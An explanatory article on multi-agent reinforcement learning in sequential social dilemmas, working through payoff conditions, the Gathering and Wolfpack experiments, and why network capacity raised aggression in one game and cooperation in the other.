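# Agent Capacity and Aggression in Sequential Social Dilemmas

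## What is a sequential social dilemma?

In a social dilemma, everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect, yet each individual has a reason to defect. Overfishing is one example. A fleet that limits its catch keeps the fish stock alive, but any single boat earns more by catching more than the others. Game theorists usually study such conflicts with a small table of payoffs for two players, who each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. A sequential social dilemma has the same conflict of interests but runs over many steps in a simulated world, so cooperation and defection are strategies that players have to learn rather than single choices.

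Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the idea of a sequential social dilemma in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). They trained pairs of artificial agents in two simple video games. In Gathering, the agents collect apples and can temporarily knock each other out of play. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey. Agents with larger neural networks attacked more often in Gathering and hunted together more often in Wolfpack. Both games can have the payoffs of the same textbook dilemma, so payoffs alone cannot explain the difference. The paper's explanation also depends on how hard each strategy is to learn.

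### Four payoffs, three games

The textbook example of a social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), a plain-language companion to the paper, uses the following prison terms. Police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer both the same deal. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies, that suspect goes free and the silent one serves three years. If both testify, each serves two. Testifying takes a year off a suspect's own sentence whatever the other does. But if both suspects reason this way, each serves two years, when each would have served one if both had stayed silent.

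Cooperation here means cooperating with the other suspect, by keeping quiet. Each player faces four possible outcomes, and each outcome has a letter:

- R, the reward, goes to a player when both cooperate.
- P, the punishment, goes to a player when both defect.
- S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who cooperates with a defector.
- T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects against a cooperator.

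A table of these payoffs is a social dilemma when it meets four conditions, which Leibo and colleagues take from earlier work by Macy and Flache:

1. R > P. Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S. Mutual cooperation beats being the sucker.
3. 2R > T + S. Mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both. At least one reason to defect exists.

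The condition on 2R ensures that two players do better by always cooperating than by taking turns defecting. Suppose R is 3 and S is 0, but T is 7. Players who take turns defecting while the other cooperates would average 3.5 each per round, more than the 3 each would get from steady cooperation. Defecting would then be part of the best joint arrangement.

The last condition contains the two motives that sort one dilemma from another. Greed is T − R, the gain from exploiting a cooperator. Fear is P − S, the loss that a player avoids by defecting against a defector. The names sound psychological, but *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* reserves them strictly for the payoff differences, with no claim about anyone's state of mind, and that is the usage here. Leibo and colleagues illustrate the conditions with three games:

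| Game | R | P | S | T | 2R against T + S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 > 4 | +1 | +1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 > 5 | +1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 8 > 3 | −1 | +1 |

A little algebra shows why the signs are enough to identify the game. Suppose a player expects the other to cooperate with probability p. The expected advantage of defecting over cooperating is then

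p × greed + (1 − p) × fear.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, this is +1 for every value of p, so defecting always gives the higher payoff. In Chicken it is 2p − 1, so defecting is better only if the other player will probably cooperate, because mutual defection is the worst outcome. In the Stag Hunt it is 1 − 2p, so defecting is better only if the other player will probably defect. A Stag Hunt player gains nothing by exploiting a cooperator and defects only from doubt that the other player will cooperate. If greed and fear are both negative, cooperating gives the higher payoff whatever the other player does, so there is no dilemma.

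### What a single table leaves out

Game theorists call a table like these a matrix game. Cooperating in a matrix game is a single move, such as a suspect's decision not to talk. Very little cooperation outside the laboratory has this form, and Leibo and colleagues list several features of real cooperation that the table leaves out.

Real dilemmas extend over time. People deplete a fishery through many actions, and no single step in Gathering amounts to "defect". The terms "cooperate" and "defect" describe patterns of behaviour, so an agent that fires its beam once by accident is hardly an aggressor. Cooperativeness also comes in degrees, since a player can be somewhat aggressive or share most of the time. Players do not choose at exactly the same time, because each can see some of what the other has begun to do and adjust. They also act on partial information, because each sees only the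 nearby part of the world and may not know where the other player is.

A suspect in the prisoner's dilemma already knows how to testify, but an agent in a sequential social dilemma has to learn from scratch how to carry out a strategy, such as hunting with a partner or hitting a moving rival. It learns this while also learning whether the strategy is worthwhile, using the same network and the same experience for both. If a strategy is too hard to carry out, the agent may never discover that it is rewarding. Adjusting the payoffs R, P, S and T cannot represent this problem, because both moves in a matrix game are available from the start.

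### From matrix game to Markov game

To put these features back, Leibo and colleagues use a Markov game, the standard mathematical model of several players acting in a changing world. At each step the world is in some state, for example the positions of all the players and apples. Each player receives an observation, which may reveal only part of the state, and picks an action. The state and the players' actions determine each player's reward and the probabilities of the possible next states. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and actions, not on earlier history.

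A policy is the rule by which a player chooses an action from what it observes. Formally it assigns to every observation a set of probabilities over the available actions. Once both players have a policy, it makes sense to ask what each can expect to earn from a given starting state. That is the long-term payoff V, the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Leibo and colleagues set it to 0.99 by default. An apple ten steps away is then worth about 0.90 of an apple now, and an apple a hundred steps away about 0.37. An ordinary matrix game is the special case with a single state, nothing hidden, and two actions that happen to bear the names "cooperate" and "defect".

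A Markov game doesn't label policies as cooperative or defecting, so the definition of a sequential social dilemma adds two non-overlapping sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting. To build the sets, a researcher picks a measurable feature of behaviour and two thresholds. In Gathering, the feature is aggressiveness, roughly how often an agent fires its beam. Policies that score below the lower threshold count as cooperative, and those above the upper threshold count as defecting. Policies in between belong to neither set, since cooperativeness is a matter of degree.

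Suppose we pick one policy from each set. If both players use the cooperative policy, each gets a long-term payoff of R. If both use the defecting policy, each gets P. If one uses the cooperative policy and the other the defecting one, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T. The game is a sequential social dilemma if, for some starting state, these four payoffs meet the same four conditions as before.

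So whether a game counts as a dilemma depends partly on which policies the researcher puts into the two sets. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) drops the thresholds and uses policies with varying degrees of cooperation, requiring only that one policy in the pair be more cooperative than the other.

The idea also extends beyond two players. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) requires that the group do better whenever a member cooperates, that a member can do better individually by defecting, and that everyone prefer universal cooperation to universal defection. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) divides these larger games into public goods dilemmas, where players are tempted to let others contribute, and commons dilemmas, where they are tempted to take too much.

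### Estimating the payoffs by playing the game

Nobody can read R, P, S and T off the rules of Gathering. The rules give the value of an apple, and the long-term payoff of an aggressive policy against a peaceful one depends on thousands of small events. Researchers estimate it by simulation instead, a method with the name empirical game-theoretic analysis. The resulting two-by-two table is an empirical payoff matrix. Leibo and colleagues proceed as follows:

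1. Train agents under conditions that favour one kind of behaviour or the other. In Gathering, plentiful apples yield peaceful agents and scarce apples yield aggressive ones. This produces a pool of cooperative policies and a pool of defecting policies.
2. For each of the two players, draw one policy from each pool.
3. Match the policies against each other in the game for one episode (one complete play), covering all four combinations: both cooperative, both defecting, and the two mixed cases.
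4. Enter the rewards in the cells of the table.
5. Repeat with fresh draws until the average in each cell stops moving.
6. Check the four conditions, and read the type of game from the signs of greed and fear.

This procedure differs slightly from the formal definition because it classifies policies by the environment they were trained in rather than by how they behave. The two classifications agree as long as scarcity reliably makes agents aggressive.

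Leibo and colleagues plot greed against fear for the many settings they tried and print no individual matrix. Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, apply the same method to a smaller game and do print the numbers. Two agents move on a five-by-five grid with a stag and two plants. If both stand on the stag's square, each earns 25. A plant is worth 2, and an agent that meets the stag alone loses 1. Hunting is the cooperative strategy and foraging for plants is the defecting one. In the version where the agents start at random squares and the stag wanders at random, 5,000 episodes gave these averages (row player's reward first):

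| | Column player uses hunting policy | Column player uses foraging policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player uses hunting policy** | 10.76, 10.81 | 0.45, 1.89 |
| **Row player uses foraging policy** | 1.95, 0.59 | 1.93, 1.89 |

For the row player, R = 10.76, S = 0.45, T = 1.95 and P = 1.93. R exceeds both P and S, and 2R (21.52) exceeds T + S (2.40). Greed is negative (1.95 − 10.76 = −8.81) and fear is positive (1.93 − 0.45 = 1.48), so the game is a Stag Hunt. The column player's figures differ a little, as expected for estimates from separately trained policies.

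The reward for a joint hunt is 25, but two hunting policies earn less than 11 each because they are not very good at hunting. If every episode brought a player either 25 or 2, an average of 10.76 would mean a successful joint hunt about 38% of the time. An empirical payoff is what a strategy earns when these particular agents carry it out, including any mistakes they make. The measured payoff therefore partly reflects how difficult the strategy is, so payoffs and difficulty are less separate in practice than in theory.

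The matrix leaves out how hard each policy was for the agents to learn. By the formula above, hunting is the better choice in this game if the other player will hunt more than about 14% of the time. Yet agents trained in the game from scratch settled almost exclusively on foraging, and neither longer training nor a search over the algorithm's settings changed that. To get any hunting policies, Yasir and colleagues first had to train agents in a modified game, where plants were worth nothing and each time step carried a small penalty, and then move them to the original game.

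Yasir and colleagues built eight versions of the game, all with the same rewards of 25, 2 and −1. The versions differed only in how much of the starting layout and of the stag's movement was random. The agents learned to hunt together much of the time in five versions but not in the other three, so the rewards alone did not determine what they learned. Yasir and colleagues conclude that games with the same matrix can lead learners to very different strategies. Their evidence falls a little short of this, because they estimated matrices only for the three versions where hunting failed, and the other five may not share the same matrix.

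*Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024), a survey of the method, discusses two more limits of any matrix of this kind. The averages carry sampling error because they come from a limited number of noisy runs. More seriously, the matrix covers only the strategies that someone put into it. A two-by-two matrix for Gathering has a row for peaceful agents and a row for aggressive ones, but none for an agent that stays peaceful until a rival attacks. If such a policy did well, the game could be quite different from the one the matrix suggests.

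### How the agents learn

The agents in the 2017 study learn by reinforcement learning, which is systematic trial and error. As Murphy (2024) outlines in *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent uses its policy to choose an action, the environment returns a new observation, and the agent seeks the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. No one shows the agent a correct move, so it must learn from the rewards alone, and these may arrive long after the actions that earned them.

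One way to cope with the delay is to learn a function called Q. For an observation o and an action a, Q(o, a) is an estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action a now and plays as well as it can afterwards. With accurate estimates the policy is trivial: take the action with the highest Q. The estimates start out worthless and improve with every step of experience. Suppose the agent takes action a, receives a reward r and finds itself facing a new observation o′. It then adjusts the old estimate:

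new Q(o, a) = old Q(o, a) + η × (r + γ × best Q(o′, a′) − old Q(o, a))

Here "best Q(o′, a′)" is the highest estimate among the actions now available, and η is the learning rate, a small number that controls the size of the correction. The term in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and one based on slightly more information, since it includes a reward the agent has received. Suppose the old estimate was 2, the reward was 1, the best estimate at the next step is 3, γ is 0.99 and η is 0.1. The new figure is 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97, the gap is 1.97, and the estimate rises to 2.197. Over many repetitions, the estimates for the moves that led to an apple come to reflect its value.

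A table can hold all the Q values for a handful of situations, but not for image observations, because almost every image is new and updating one entry doesn't change the others. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced the table with a neural network called a deep Q-network, or DQN, which takes an image as input and outputs a Q value for each possible action. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between the two estimates. The system learned to play seven Atari games from the screen alone and beat all earlier methods on six of them.

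In their 2017 study, Leibo and colleagues give each agent its own DQN. During training, the agent sometimes ignores its estimates and acts at random, because otherwise it would never try actions with low estimates. The share of random actions falls from 100% at the start to 10%. Each agent also stores its recent experience, 100,000 steps by default, and trains on random samples from it. New experience replaces old. Mnih and colleagues give two reasons why random sampling helps. Successive moments in a game are nearly identical, which makes them poor training data. An agent that learns only from its latest behaviour can also get caught in a loop, where a preference for moving left produces mostly experience of the left-hand side.

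That turnover matters because the game has two learners. Each treats the other as part of the environment, an approach called independent learning. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) explains that if the other player had a fixed policy, the environment would obey stable rules and single-agent methods would suffice. But the other player is learning too. Early in training, an agent can safely walk towards the apples in front of a rival because the rival fires at random. Later the rival may have learned to aim, and the same action in the same situation has a worse result. The agent's earlier estimate of that action's value, though right at the time, is then out of date.

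Because the rules shift in this way, single-agent learning is no longer mathematically guaranteed to settle on a good policy. Researchers use independent learning anyway, partly because it scales easily to many agents, as *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) notes. Leibo and colleagues treat the instability as part of what they want to study, since they ask what social behaviour emerges when everyone follows a given learning rule, rather than how an agent ought to play. They also accept that independent learning limits what their agents can work out. An agent can learn that a nearby rival facing it is dangerous, but it cannot reason that attacking today will teach the rival to attack tomorrow, because it does not model the rival as learning.

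## How did the Gathering and Wolfpack experiments work?

Gathering and Wolfpack use the same simple game engine and the same kind of learning agent, but players earn reward differently in each game. Leibo and colleagues could therefore train these agents in both games, change each game's settings, and compare what the agents learned to do.

### The common set-up

Both games take place on a flat grid. At each step a player chooses one of eight actions: step forward, backward, left or right, turn left, turn right, fire a beam, or stand still. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

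A player observes a colour image covering 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side, or 16 rows of 21 squares with three colour values each. The image turns with the player and shows nothing behind it, so a rival can approach from the back unnoticed. Each player appears blue in its own image, while a teammate appears light blue and an opponent red. The policy depends only on the current image, so an agent keeps no record of a rival that has just left its view.

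The image enters a deep Q-network with two hidden layers of 32 units and one output for each action. If the layers are fully connected, the network has about 33,600 parameters. In both games, the discount factor is the default 0.99, and agents gradually take fewer random actions, as described earlier.

### Gathering

In Gathering, two players collect apples worth one point each. A collected apple returns after a fixed number of steps. Players can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the target from the game for a fixed number of steps. Hitting a rival earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to keep the rival from collecting apples.

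Leibo and colleagues varied how long an apple takes to return, which controls how scarce apples are, and how long a tagged player stays out. They call the removal time "conflict cost", which describes its effect on the victim better than its effect on the attacker, because a longer removal makes a successful attack worth more.

The researchers trained agents for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes, under many combinations of the two settings and measured how often the agents fired. Agents fired more when apples returned slowly and when tagged players stayed out longer. These differences appeared quite early in training and mostly lasted. When further training changed the rate of fire, it almost always increased it.

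A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why both settings matter. Suppose two peaceful players each collect 0.1 apples per step, and a player alone collects 0.2. An attacker needs five steps to tag its rival and collects nothing while it aims. A peaceful rival keeps collecting at its usual rate until it is out, and then stays out for 25 steps. One cycle of aiming and removal therefore lasts 30 steps, and the players earn the following in that time:

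| Outcome for a player | Apples per 30 steps | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| R, both peaceful | 3.0 | 30 × 0.1 |
| T, attacks a peaceful rival | 5.0 | 25 × 0.2 |
| S, peaceful against an attacker | 0.5 | 5 × 0.1 |
| P, both attack and take turns winning | 2.5 | half of 25 × 0.2 |

These numbers form a Prisoner's Dilemma, with greed and fear both equal to 2. If the removal lasts only five steps, a cycle lasts ten, and the attacker collects 5 × 0.2 = 1 apple, exactly what it would have collected by sharing. If the removal stays long but apples are so plentiful that each player can collect 0.2 per step even with a rival present, two peaceful players collect 6 apples each per 30 steps and an attacker only 5, so attacking wastes time. Leibo and colleagues give the same explanation for the peace they observed in very rich worlds, where apples return faster than one agent can collect them, so removing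 the other agent gains nothing.

### Why the only peaceful player does worst

To find out which dilemma Gathering contains, Leibo and colleagues used the method from the previous section to estimate a payoff matrix for each combination of settings. The peaceful policies came from worlds with plentiful apples and short removals, and the aggressive ones from worlds with scarce apples and long removals. Some combinations were not social dilemmas. Most of the others were Prisoner's Dilemmas, which contain both greed and fear.

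Greed arises because an attacker can have all the apples while its rival is away. There is also fear, because a player does better in a fight than as the peaceful victim of an attack. When both players are aggressive, they typically take turns tagging each other, so each spends some time out of the game but also gets some time alone with the apples. A peaceful player facing an aggressive one also spends time out of the game, but it never gets the apples to itself because it never removes its rival. In the table above, a player gets 2.5 apples when both are aggressive and 0.5 when it is the peaceful victim.

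Two aggressive players still each collect fewer apples than two peaceful players would, because they spend time aiming instead of collecting.

The argument assumes that two aggressive players take turns removing each other. If they usually removed each other at the same moment, neither could collect apples. P in the example would drop to 0, below the peaceful victim's 0.5, so fear would turn negative. The game would then be Chicken, in which a player facing an aggressor does best to stay peaceful. Whether Gathering is a Prisoner's Dilemma thus depends partly on details such as how often two shots land together.

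### Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, which is captured when either wolf touches it. If the other wolf is within a certain distance at that moment, called the capture radius, both wolves receive a team reward. Otherwise, only the capturing wolf receives a reward, the smaller lone reward. Leibo and colleagues explain the difference by imagining scavengers, who might take the carcass from one wolf but not from two.

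The settings in this game are the capture radius and the group benefit, which is the ratio of the team reward to the lone reward. Behaviour is measured by the lone-wolf capture rate, which is two minus the average number of wolves present at a capture. Each capture has one or two wolves present, so the rate equals the share of captures with only one. For example, an average of 1.7 wolves gives a rate of 0.3, meaning three captures in ten were solitary.

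A larger group benefit and a larger radius each led to more wolves per capture. The group benefit had this effect because a wolf beside the prey with no partner in range must choose between capturing now for the lone reward and waiting for a possible team reward. If waiting has no other downside, it is the better choice whenever the chance that the partner arrives before the prey escapes is greater than the lone reward divided by the team reward. That chance must exceed 50% if the team reward is twice the lone one, but only 20% if it is five times as large. Discounting raises this threshold a little, since a reward 20 steps away is worth about 18% less than the same reward now.

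The wolves developed two ways of capturing prey as a team, neither of which was programmed. In one, a wolf found the prey first and waited for its partner, which required staying near a moving prey without touching it. In the other, the wolves found each other first and then hunted together, which required keeping track of the partner throughout the hunt.

### Three dilemmas in one game

For the Wolfpack matrices, Leibo and colleagues took cooperative policies from worlds with a large radius and group benefit, and defecting policies from worlds where both were small. The resulting matrices varied with the settings and included all three standard dilemmas: Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt.

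The paper explains greed and fear for Gathering but not for Wolfpack, so this is only a plausible reading. Fear would arise because there is only one prey, and a wolf that waits for its partner gets nothing if the partner captures the prey outside the waiting wolf's range. Greed could arise because a wolf that never waits can still collect team rewards when its partner happens to stay close. If the team reward is large enough, though, two cooperating wolves may do so well that neither would gain by exploiting the other, which leaves only fear and makes the game a Stag Hunt. For the game to be Chicken, a cooperative wolf paired with a lone hunter would have to do better than a second lone hunter would, perhaps because it follows its partner and is in range for many of the captures.

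The paper's main argument relies on both games being Prisoner's Dilemmas, but Wolfpack is one only at some settings. Where its payoff matrix is a Stag Hunt, the incentives differ from those in most of Gathering, so the payoffs could explain a difference in behaviour between the games.

### What beam use captures

Aggressiveness in Gathering is the number of times an agent fires, divided by the number of steps in which both players are in the game. Counting only those steps corrects for the agent's success at removing its rival. For example, if an agent fires 40 times in 200 steps and its rival is out of play for the other 800 steps of the episode, its firing rate is 20%, whereas counting every step would make it only 4%.

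The measure can be applied without judging what an agent was trying to do. It also seems to track the difference between cooperation and defection in this game. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* trained a separate network to tell cooperative from defecting Gathering agents from their play, and identifies firing frequency as the main clue.

But this measure counts misses as well as hits, so an agent that fires ten shots per successful tag looks five times as aggressive as one that fires two. Better aim could therefore lower an agent's aggression score even if its rival spends just as long out of the game. The count also doesn't distinguish unprovoked attacks from return fire.

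Some shots come from random exploration and don't reflect learned aggression. A random action has a one in eight chance of firing the beam. At the start of training, when every action is random, an agent present for a whole 1,000-step episode fires about 125 times. At the final exploration rate of 10%, random actions still produce about a dozen shots per 1,000 steps. If agents keep exploring while their aggression is measured, this adds a small amount to every score. Agents can still be compared with each other, but any threshold for calling one "peaceful" has to allow for these random shots.

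One alternative is to count the results of firing. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) uses a ten-player version of Gathering in which language models write the players' programs. In this version, apples return after 25 steps, and two hits remove a player for 25 steps. The paper's measure, "peace", is the average number of players in the game at each step. It ignores missed shots, so two agents that fired constantly and always missed would have a perfect score. It also describes the group as a whole, so it cannot identify the aggressor.

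The Peace score would also have been a poor measure for the 2017 experiment, because Leibo and colleagues wanted to know how removal time changes behaviour. Longer removals would lower the score even if the agents behaved exactly as before, since each tag would take more steps of play from the victim. A count of shots doesn't have this problem. Reporting hits as well as shots would have partly separated intent from skill.

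A larger problem with both measures is that they treat cooperation as the absence of fighting. Peaceful players can still get in each other's way by heading for the same apple. Gallego includes a simple program that walks to the nearest apple and never fires, and ten copies of it together collect 1.29 apples per step. His best programs average 4.59. These programs assign each player a territory and also don't use the beam. Measured by beam use, the two groups are equally cooperative, though one collects more than three times as many apples. Some of that difference may come from better programming in general, but beam use would not reflect it in any case.

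### What wolves per capture captures

The lone-wolf capture rate is closer to measuring an outcome than beam use is, since it records where the wolves were when a capture happened, but it doesn't show whether they meant to be there. A second wolf may be in range because it joined the hunt or because it happened to be wandering past.

A larger capture radius makes it more likely that a second wolf is within range by chance when the prey is caught. The capture area is a diamond around the prey containing 2r² + 2r + 1 squares, where r is the radius in steps, so a radius of 2 gives 13 squares, a radius of 4 gives 41 and a radius of 6 gives 85. Two wolves that moved in exactly the same way at all three radii would record more team captures at a radius of 6. The rise in wolves per capture with a larger radius is therefore partly due to how captures are counted. It may also reflect learning, since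 a larger radius makes it easier for wolves to earn the team reward and so discover its value. The effect of the group benefit is better evidence of learned cooperation, because changing the size of a reward does not change which wolves count as present.

A capture would also count as fully cooperative if one wolf did all the chasing while the other only stayed near enough to share the reward. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) found similar behavior in a version of Tag where two chasers have to work together to catch a runner. Chasers trained as independent learners often ended up free-riding. This shows that similar training can produce free-riding, but not that the wolves did it, since Tag is a different game and the chasers used a different learning algorithm.

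The rate also leaves out the number of captures. A pair that catches the prey three times in an episode, always together, scores as perfectly cooperative, while a pair with twenty captures, ten of them solitary, scores 0.5 despite making more team captures. One needs the rewards as well as the rate to tell whether cooperation benefits the agents.

### Policies away from home

Choosing policies by the environment they were trained in affects the payoff matrices. Leibo and colleagues estimated a matrix for each setting, but used policies trained at the extremes of the range. A peaceful Gathering policy was trained where apples were plentiful and rivals seldom fired, so it had little chance to learn to dodge. Against an attacker where apples are scarcer, it may be an unusually easy target, which would lower S and raise T. It may also be worse at finding scarce apples than an agent trained among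 them, which would lower R. All three errors would make greed or fear look larger, and so make a Prisoner's Dilemma more likely to appear. A peaceful agent with some experience of being shot at might produce a different matrix.

*Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* avoids much of this problem by changing the agents' rewards instead of the world. During training, each agent receives its own points plus a fraction of the other's, 0 for the defecting policies and 0.5 for the cooperative ones. The paper objects to the 2017 method mainly on practical grounds, because varying the world requires understanding it well in advance and having access to the game's code. In its version of Gathering, apples return after 40 steps and tagged players after 20, and the agents use a different learning algorithm. The payoffs again form a Prisoner's Dilemma, which is good support for the 2017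 result, though it covers only one combination of settings.

A further difficulty is that the cooperative and defecting policies trained in different worlds, so every mixed match in the matrices pairs agents that had not trained together. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) measured how much this can matter in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They repeated the same training several times, changing only the random numbers, and then paired players from different runs.

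In a game of laser tag, hitting the other player earns a point and sends that player to a new starting place. On a small map, the original pairs earned 30.44 points per episode between them, while pairs of strangers earned 20.03, about 34% less. The loss was 72% on a map where the agents could observe less of the world at once. In a version with apples and no tagging, there was almost no difference, 147.34 points against 146.89. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that the apple collectors didn't need to coordinate, so their partners hardly mattered.

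If the same holds in the 2017 games, the value of R in Gathering should be fairly reliable, since peaceful collecting needs little from the other player. The payoffs in the cells with an attacker are less certain. In Wolfpack, even R is uncertain, because a joint hunt depends on the partner's habits. A wolf that learned to wait beside the prey may do badly with one that learned to meet up first, even though each counts as cooperative in its own training. The chasers in the 2026 Tag experiment also did much worse with unfamiliar partners. A low R makes greed, T − R, look larger than it would be for a practised pair, and could make a Stag Hunt look like a Prisoner's Dilemma.

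## Why did larger networks fight more in Gathering and cooperate more in Wolfpack?

Leibo and colleagues attribute both results to how hard each policy is to learn. In Gathering, the hostile policy is harder to learn than the peaceful one, while in Wolfpack, the cooperative policy is harder to learn than the solitary one. Larger networks are better able to learn the harder policy, so they fight more in Gathering and hunt together more in Wolfpack.

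### The comparison

In a third experiment, the researchers kept the two games but trained agents with two different numbers of hidden units, which they loosely interpret as cognitive capacity. Agents with larger networks fired more often in Gathering. In Wolfpack, they had a lower lone-wolf capture rate, meaning both wolves were in range for a larger share of captures.

The paper's text gives the direction of these effects but not the two network sizes or how far apart the results were. In their companion article, Leibo and colleagues plot one curve for each size. Both Gathering curves rise as apples become scarcer, and the larger network's curve is always higher. Both Wolfpack curves fall as the group benefit grows, and the larger network's curve is lower. Scarcity and group benefit therefore affected both sizes of network in the same direction, and network size raised or lowered the whole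 curve.

The same experiment also varied how steeply the agents discount future rewards and how much past experience they store for training.

| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Less discounting of future rewards | More firing | More solitary captures |
| Larger store of experience | Less firing | Fewer solitary captures |
| Larger network | More firing | Fewer solitary captures |

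Only network size had opposite effects on defection in the two games. Leibo and colleagues also compared agents that stored 100,000 steps of experience with agents that stored a million. They think the larger store, which holds more examples of the other agent's behaviour, helps agents in Gathering avoid being hit more than it helps them aim, and gives agents in Wolfpack more opportunity to learn to coordinate.

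"Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas" explains the discounting result by arguing that tagging a rival brings a reward only later, through apples collected while the rival is away, so it appeals more to an agent that values later rewards. The paper offers this explanation only for Gathering. In Wolfpack, waiting for a partner also means giving up a reward now for a larger one later, so by the same reasoning patient wolves should cooperate more, yet they cooperated less. Plausible reasoning about incentives can evidently give the wrong prediction in these games, so there is reason to examine the explanation for network size closely too.

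### Why one policy is harder than the other

A peaceful player in Gathering has to find apples and walk to them. The apples don't move, and the other player's position makes little difference to the best route. An attacker has to hit a moving rival twice with its beam, so the right moment to fire depends on where the rival is and which way the attacker is facing. The attacker must also learn that firing is worthwhile, even though the benefit comes only later, as extra apples.

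In Wolfpack, a lone hunter needs to chase the prey and touch it. A cooperative wolf must also keep track of its partner and touch the prey only when the partner is within the capture radius.

In both games, then, the harder policy includes the easier one. An attacker that can't collect apples gains nothing by removing its rival, and a wolf that can't catch prey is no use as a hunting partner. A small network could therefore plausibly learn only the easier policy. All its outputs depend on the same few hidden units, and if finding apples uses all of them, the network has little capacity for tracking a rival.

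That last step is an interpretation. Leibo and colleagues infer each policy's difficulty from what it requires, and they report no separate measure of it, such as the smallest network that can learn to aim. Without one, we risk calling a policy difficult because larger networks use it more, and then using that difficulty to explain why they do.

Neither cooperation nor defection is inherently harder. In the paper's example of a narrow corridor, stepping aside for a partner takes coordination, but so does blocking a rival. A game can also have more than one way to cooperate. Peaceful players in Gathering can ignore each other or, more efficiently, avoid going for the same apple. The explanation of the network-size result concerns the simpler approach of ignoring each other.

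### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the same improvement in skill can produce either result. Suppose an agent misses out on 5 points of reward whenever it attempts a difficult manoeuvre, and receives 10 points if the manoeuvre succeeds. If the chance of success is q, the average net gain is 10q − 5, so the manoeuvre is worth attempting only if it succeeds more than half the time.

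| Chance of success | Average result |
|---|---|
| 30% | 3 − 5 = −2 |
| 50% | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| 80% | 8 − 5 = +3 |

Suppose an agent gives up 5 points to attempt a manoeuvre and gains 10 if it succeeds. A small network that succeeds 30% of the time does better without the manoeuvre, while a large one that succeeds 80% of the time does better with it. The same calculation applies to both games. If the manoeuvre is an attack in Gathering, the 5 points are apples missed while aiming and the 10 are extra apples collected while the rival is away, so the large network is more aggressive. If it is a joint hunt in Wolfpack, the 5 points are solitary captures passed up while waiting and the 10 are the wolf's team reward, so the large network is more cooperative.

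Training could turn a modest difference in learning ability into a large difference in behaviour. A beginner that succeeds at the manoeuvre 30% of the time loses 2 points per attempt on average, so its estimate of the manoeuvre's value falls and it stops trying, except when it acts at random. It would have to keep practising at a loss to get past 50%. Random actions provide some of this practice early in training, but they become rarer later. A larger network that learns more from the same attempts might reach 50% before random actions become too rare, while a smaller one might never reach it.

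The example treats success as depending on one agent, but both manoeuvres involve two. If each wolf in a joint hunt does its part correctly with probability q, independently of the other, the hunt succeeds with probability q². Each wolf must then be right more than 71% of the time for the hunt to be worthwhile. Two wolves at 80% succeed together 64% of the time and gain an average of 1.4 points each, compared with 3 if success depended on only one of them.

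In Gathering, by contrast, a skilled rival makes an attack less likely to succeed because it can dodge. Suppose a larger network raises the chance of hitting an unskilled target to 80%, but rivals with equally large networks dodge half of those attacks. The success rate is then 40%, the average result is −1, and larger networks should fight less. They actually fought more, so on this explanation the extra hidden units must have improved aiming more than dodging. Yet to explain the effect of stored experience, Leibo and colleagues suppose that it improves dodging more than aiming. Both may be true, but they don't explain why capacity would help the attacker more while experience would help the target more.

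### What the explanation predicts

Scarcity changes how much an attack can gain. In the worked example, let the cost stay at 5 points and the gain vary:

| Gain if the attack succeeds | Success rate needed | Average result at 30% | Average result at 80% | Who should attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (plentiful apples) | Over 100% | −3.8 | −1.8 | Neither |
| 10 | 50% | −2 | +3 | Only the large network |
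| 20 (very scarce apples) | 25% | +1 | +11 | Both |

The difference between large and small networks should therefore be greatest at intermediate scarcity. It should disappear when apples are so plentiful that even a perfect attack isn't worth the time, and shrink when they are so scarce that even a clumsy attack is. The same argument applies to Wolfpack. If the team reward is barely larger than the lone reward, wolves have little reason to wait for a partner, and if it is enormous, even badly coordinated wolves should try to hunt together.

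The discounting results support the prediction for plentiful apples. When apples were very abundant, even the agents that valued the future most did not learn to attack, and a larger network would gain no more from attacking there. But in the companion article, Leibo and colleagues write that higher-capacity agents tagged more "no matter how we vary the scarcity of apples". Taken literally, this includes abundant apples, where the explanation predicts no difference.

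The conflict may be slight. The two curves could nearly meet when apples are plentiful, or the comparison might not include the most abundant worlds. Random exploration is an unlikely explanation, since it should add about the same number of shots for both network sizes. But if the gap stayed just as wide as apples became plentiful, something other than the benefit of attacking would have to be making large networks fire.

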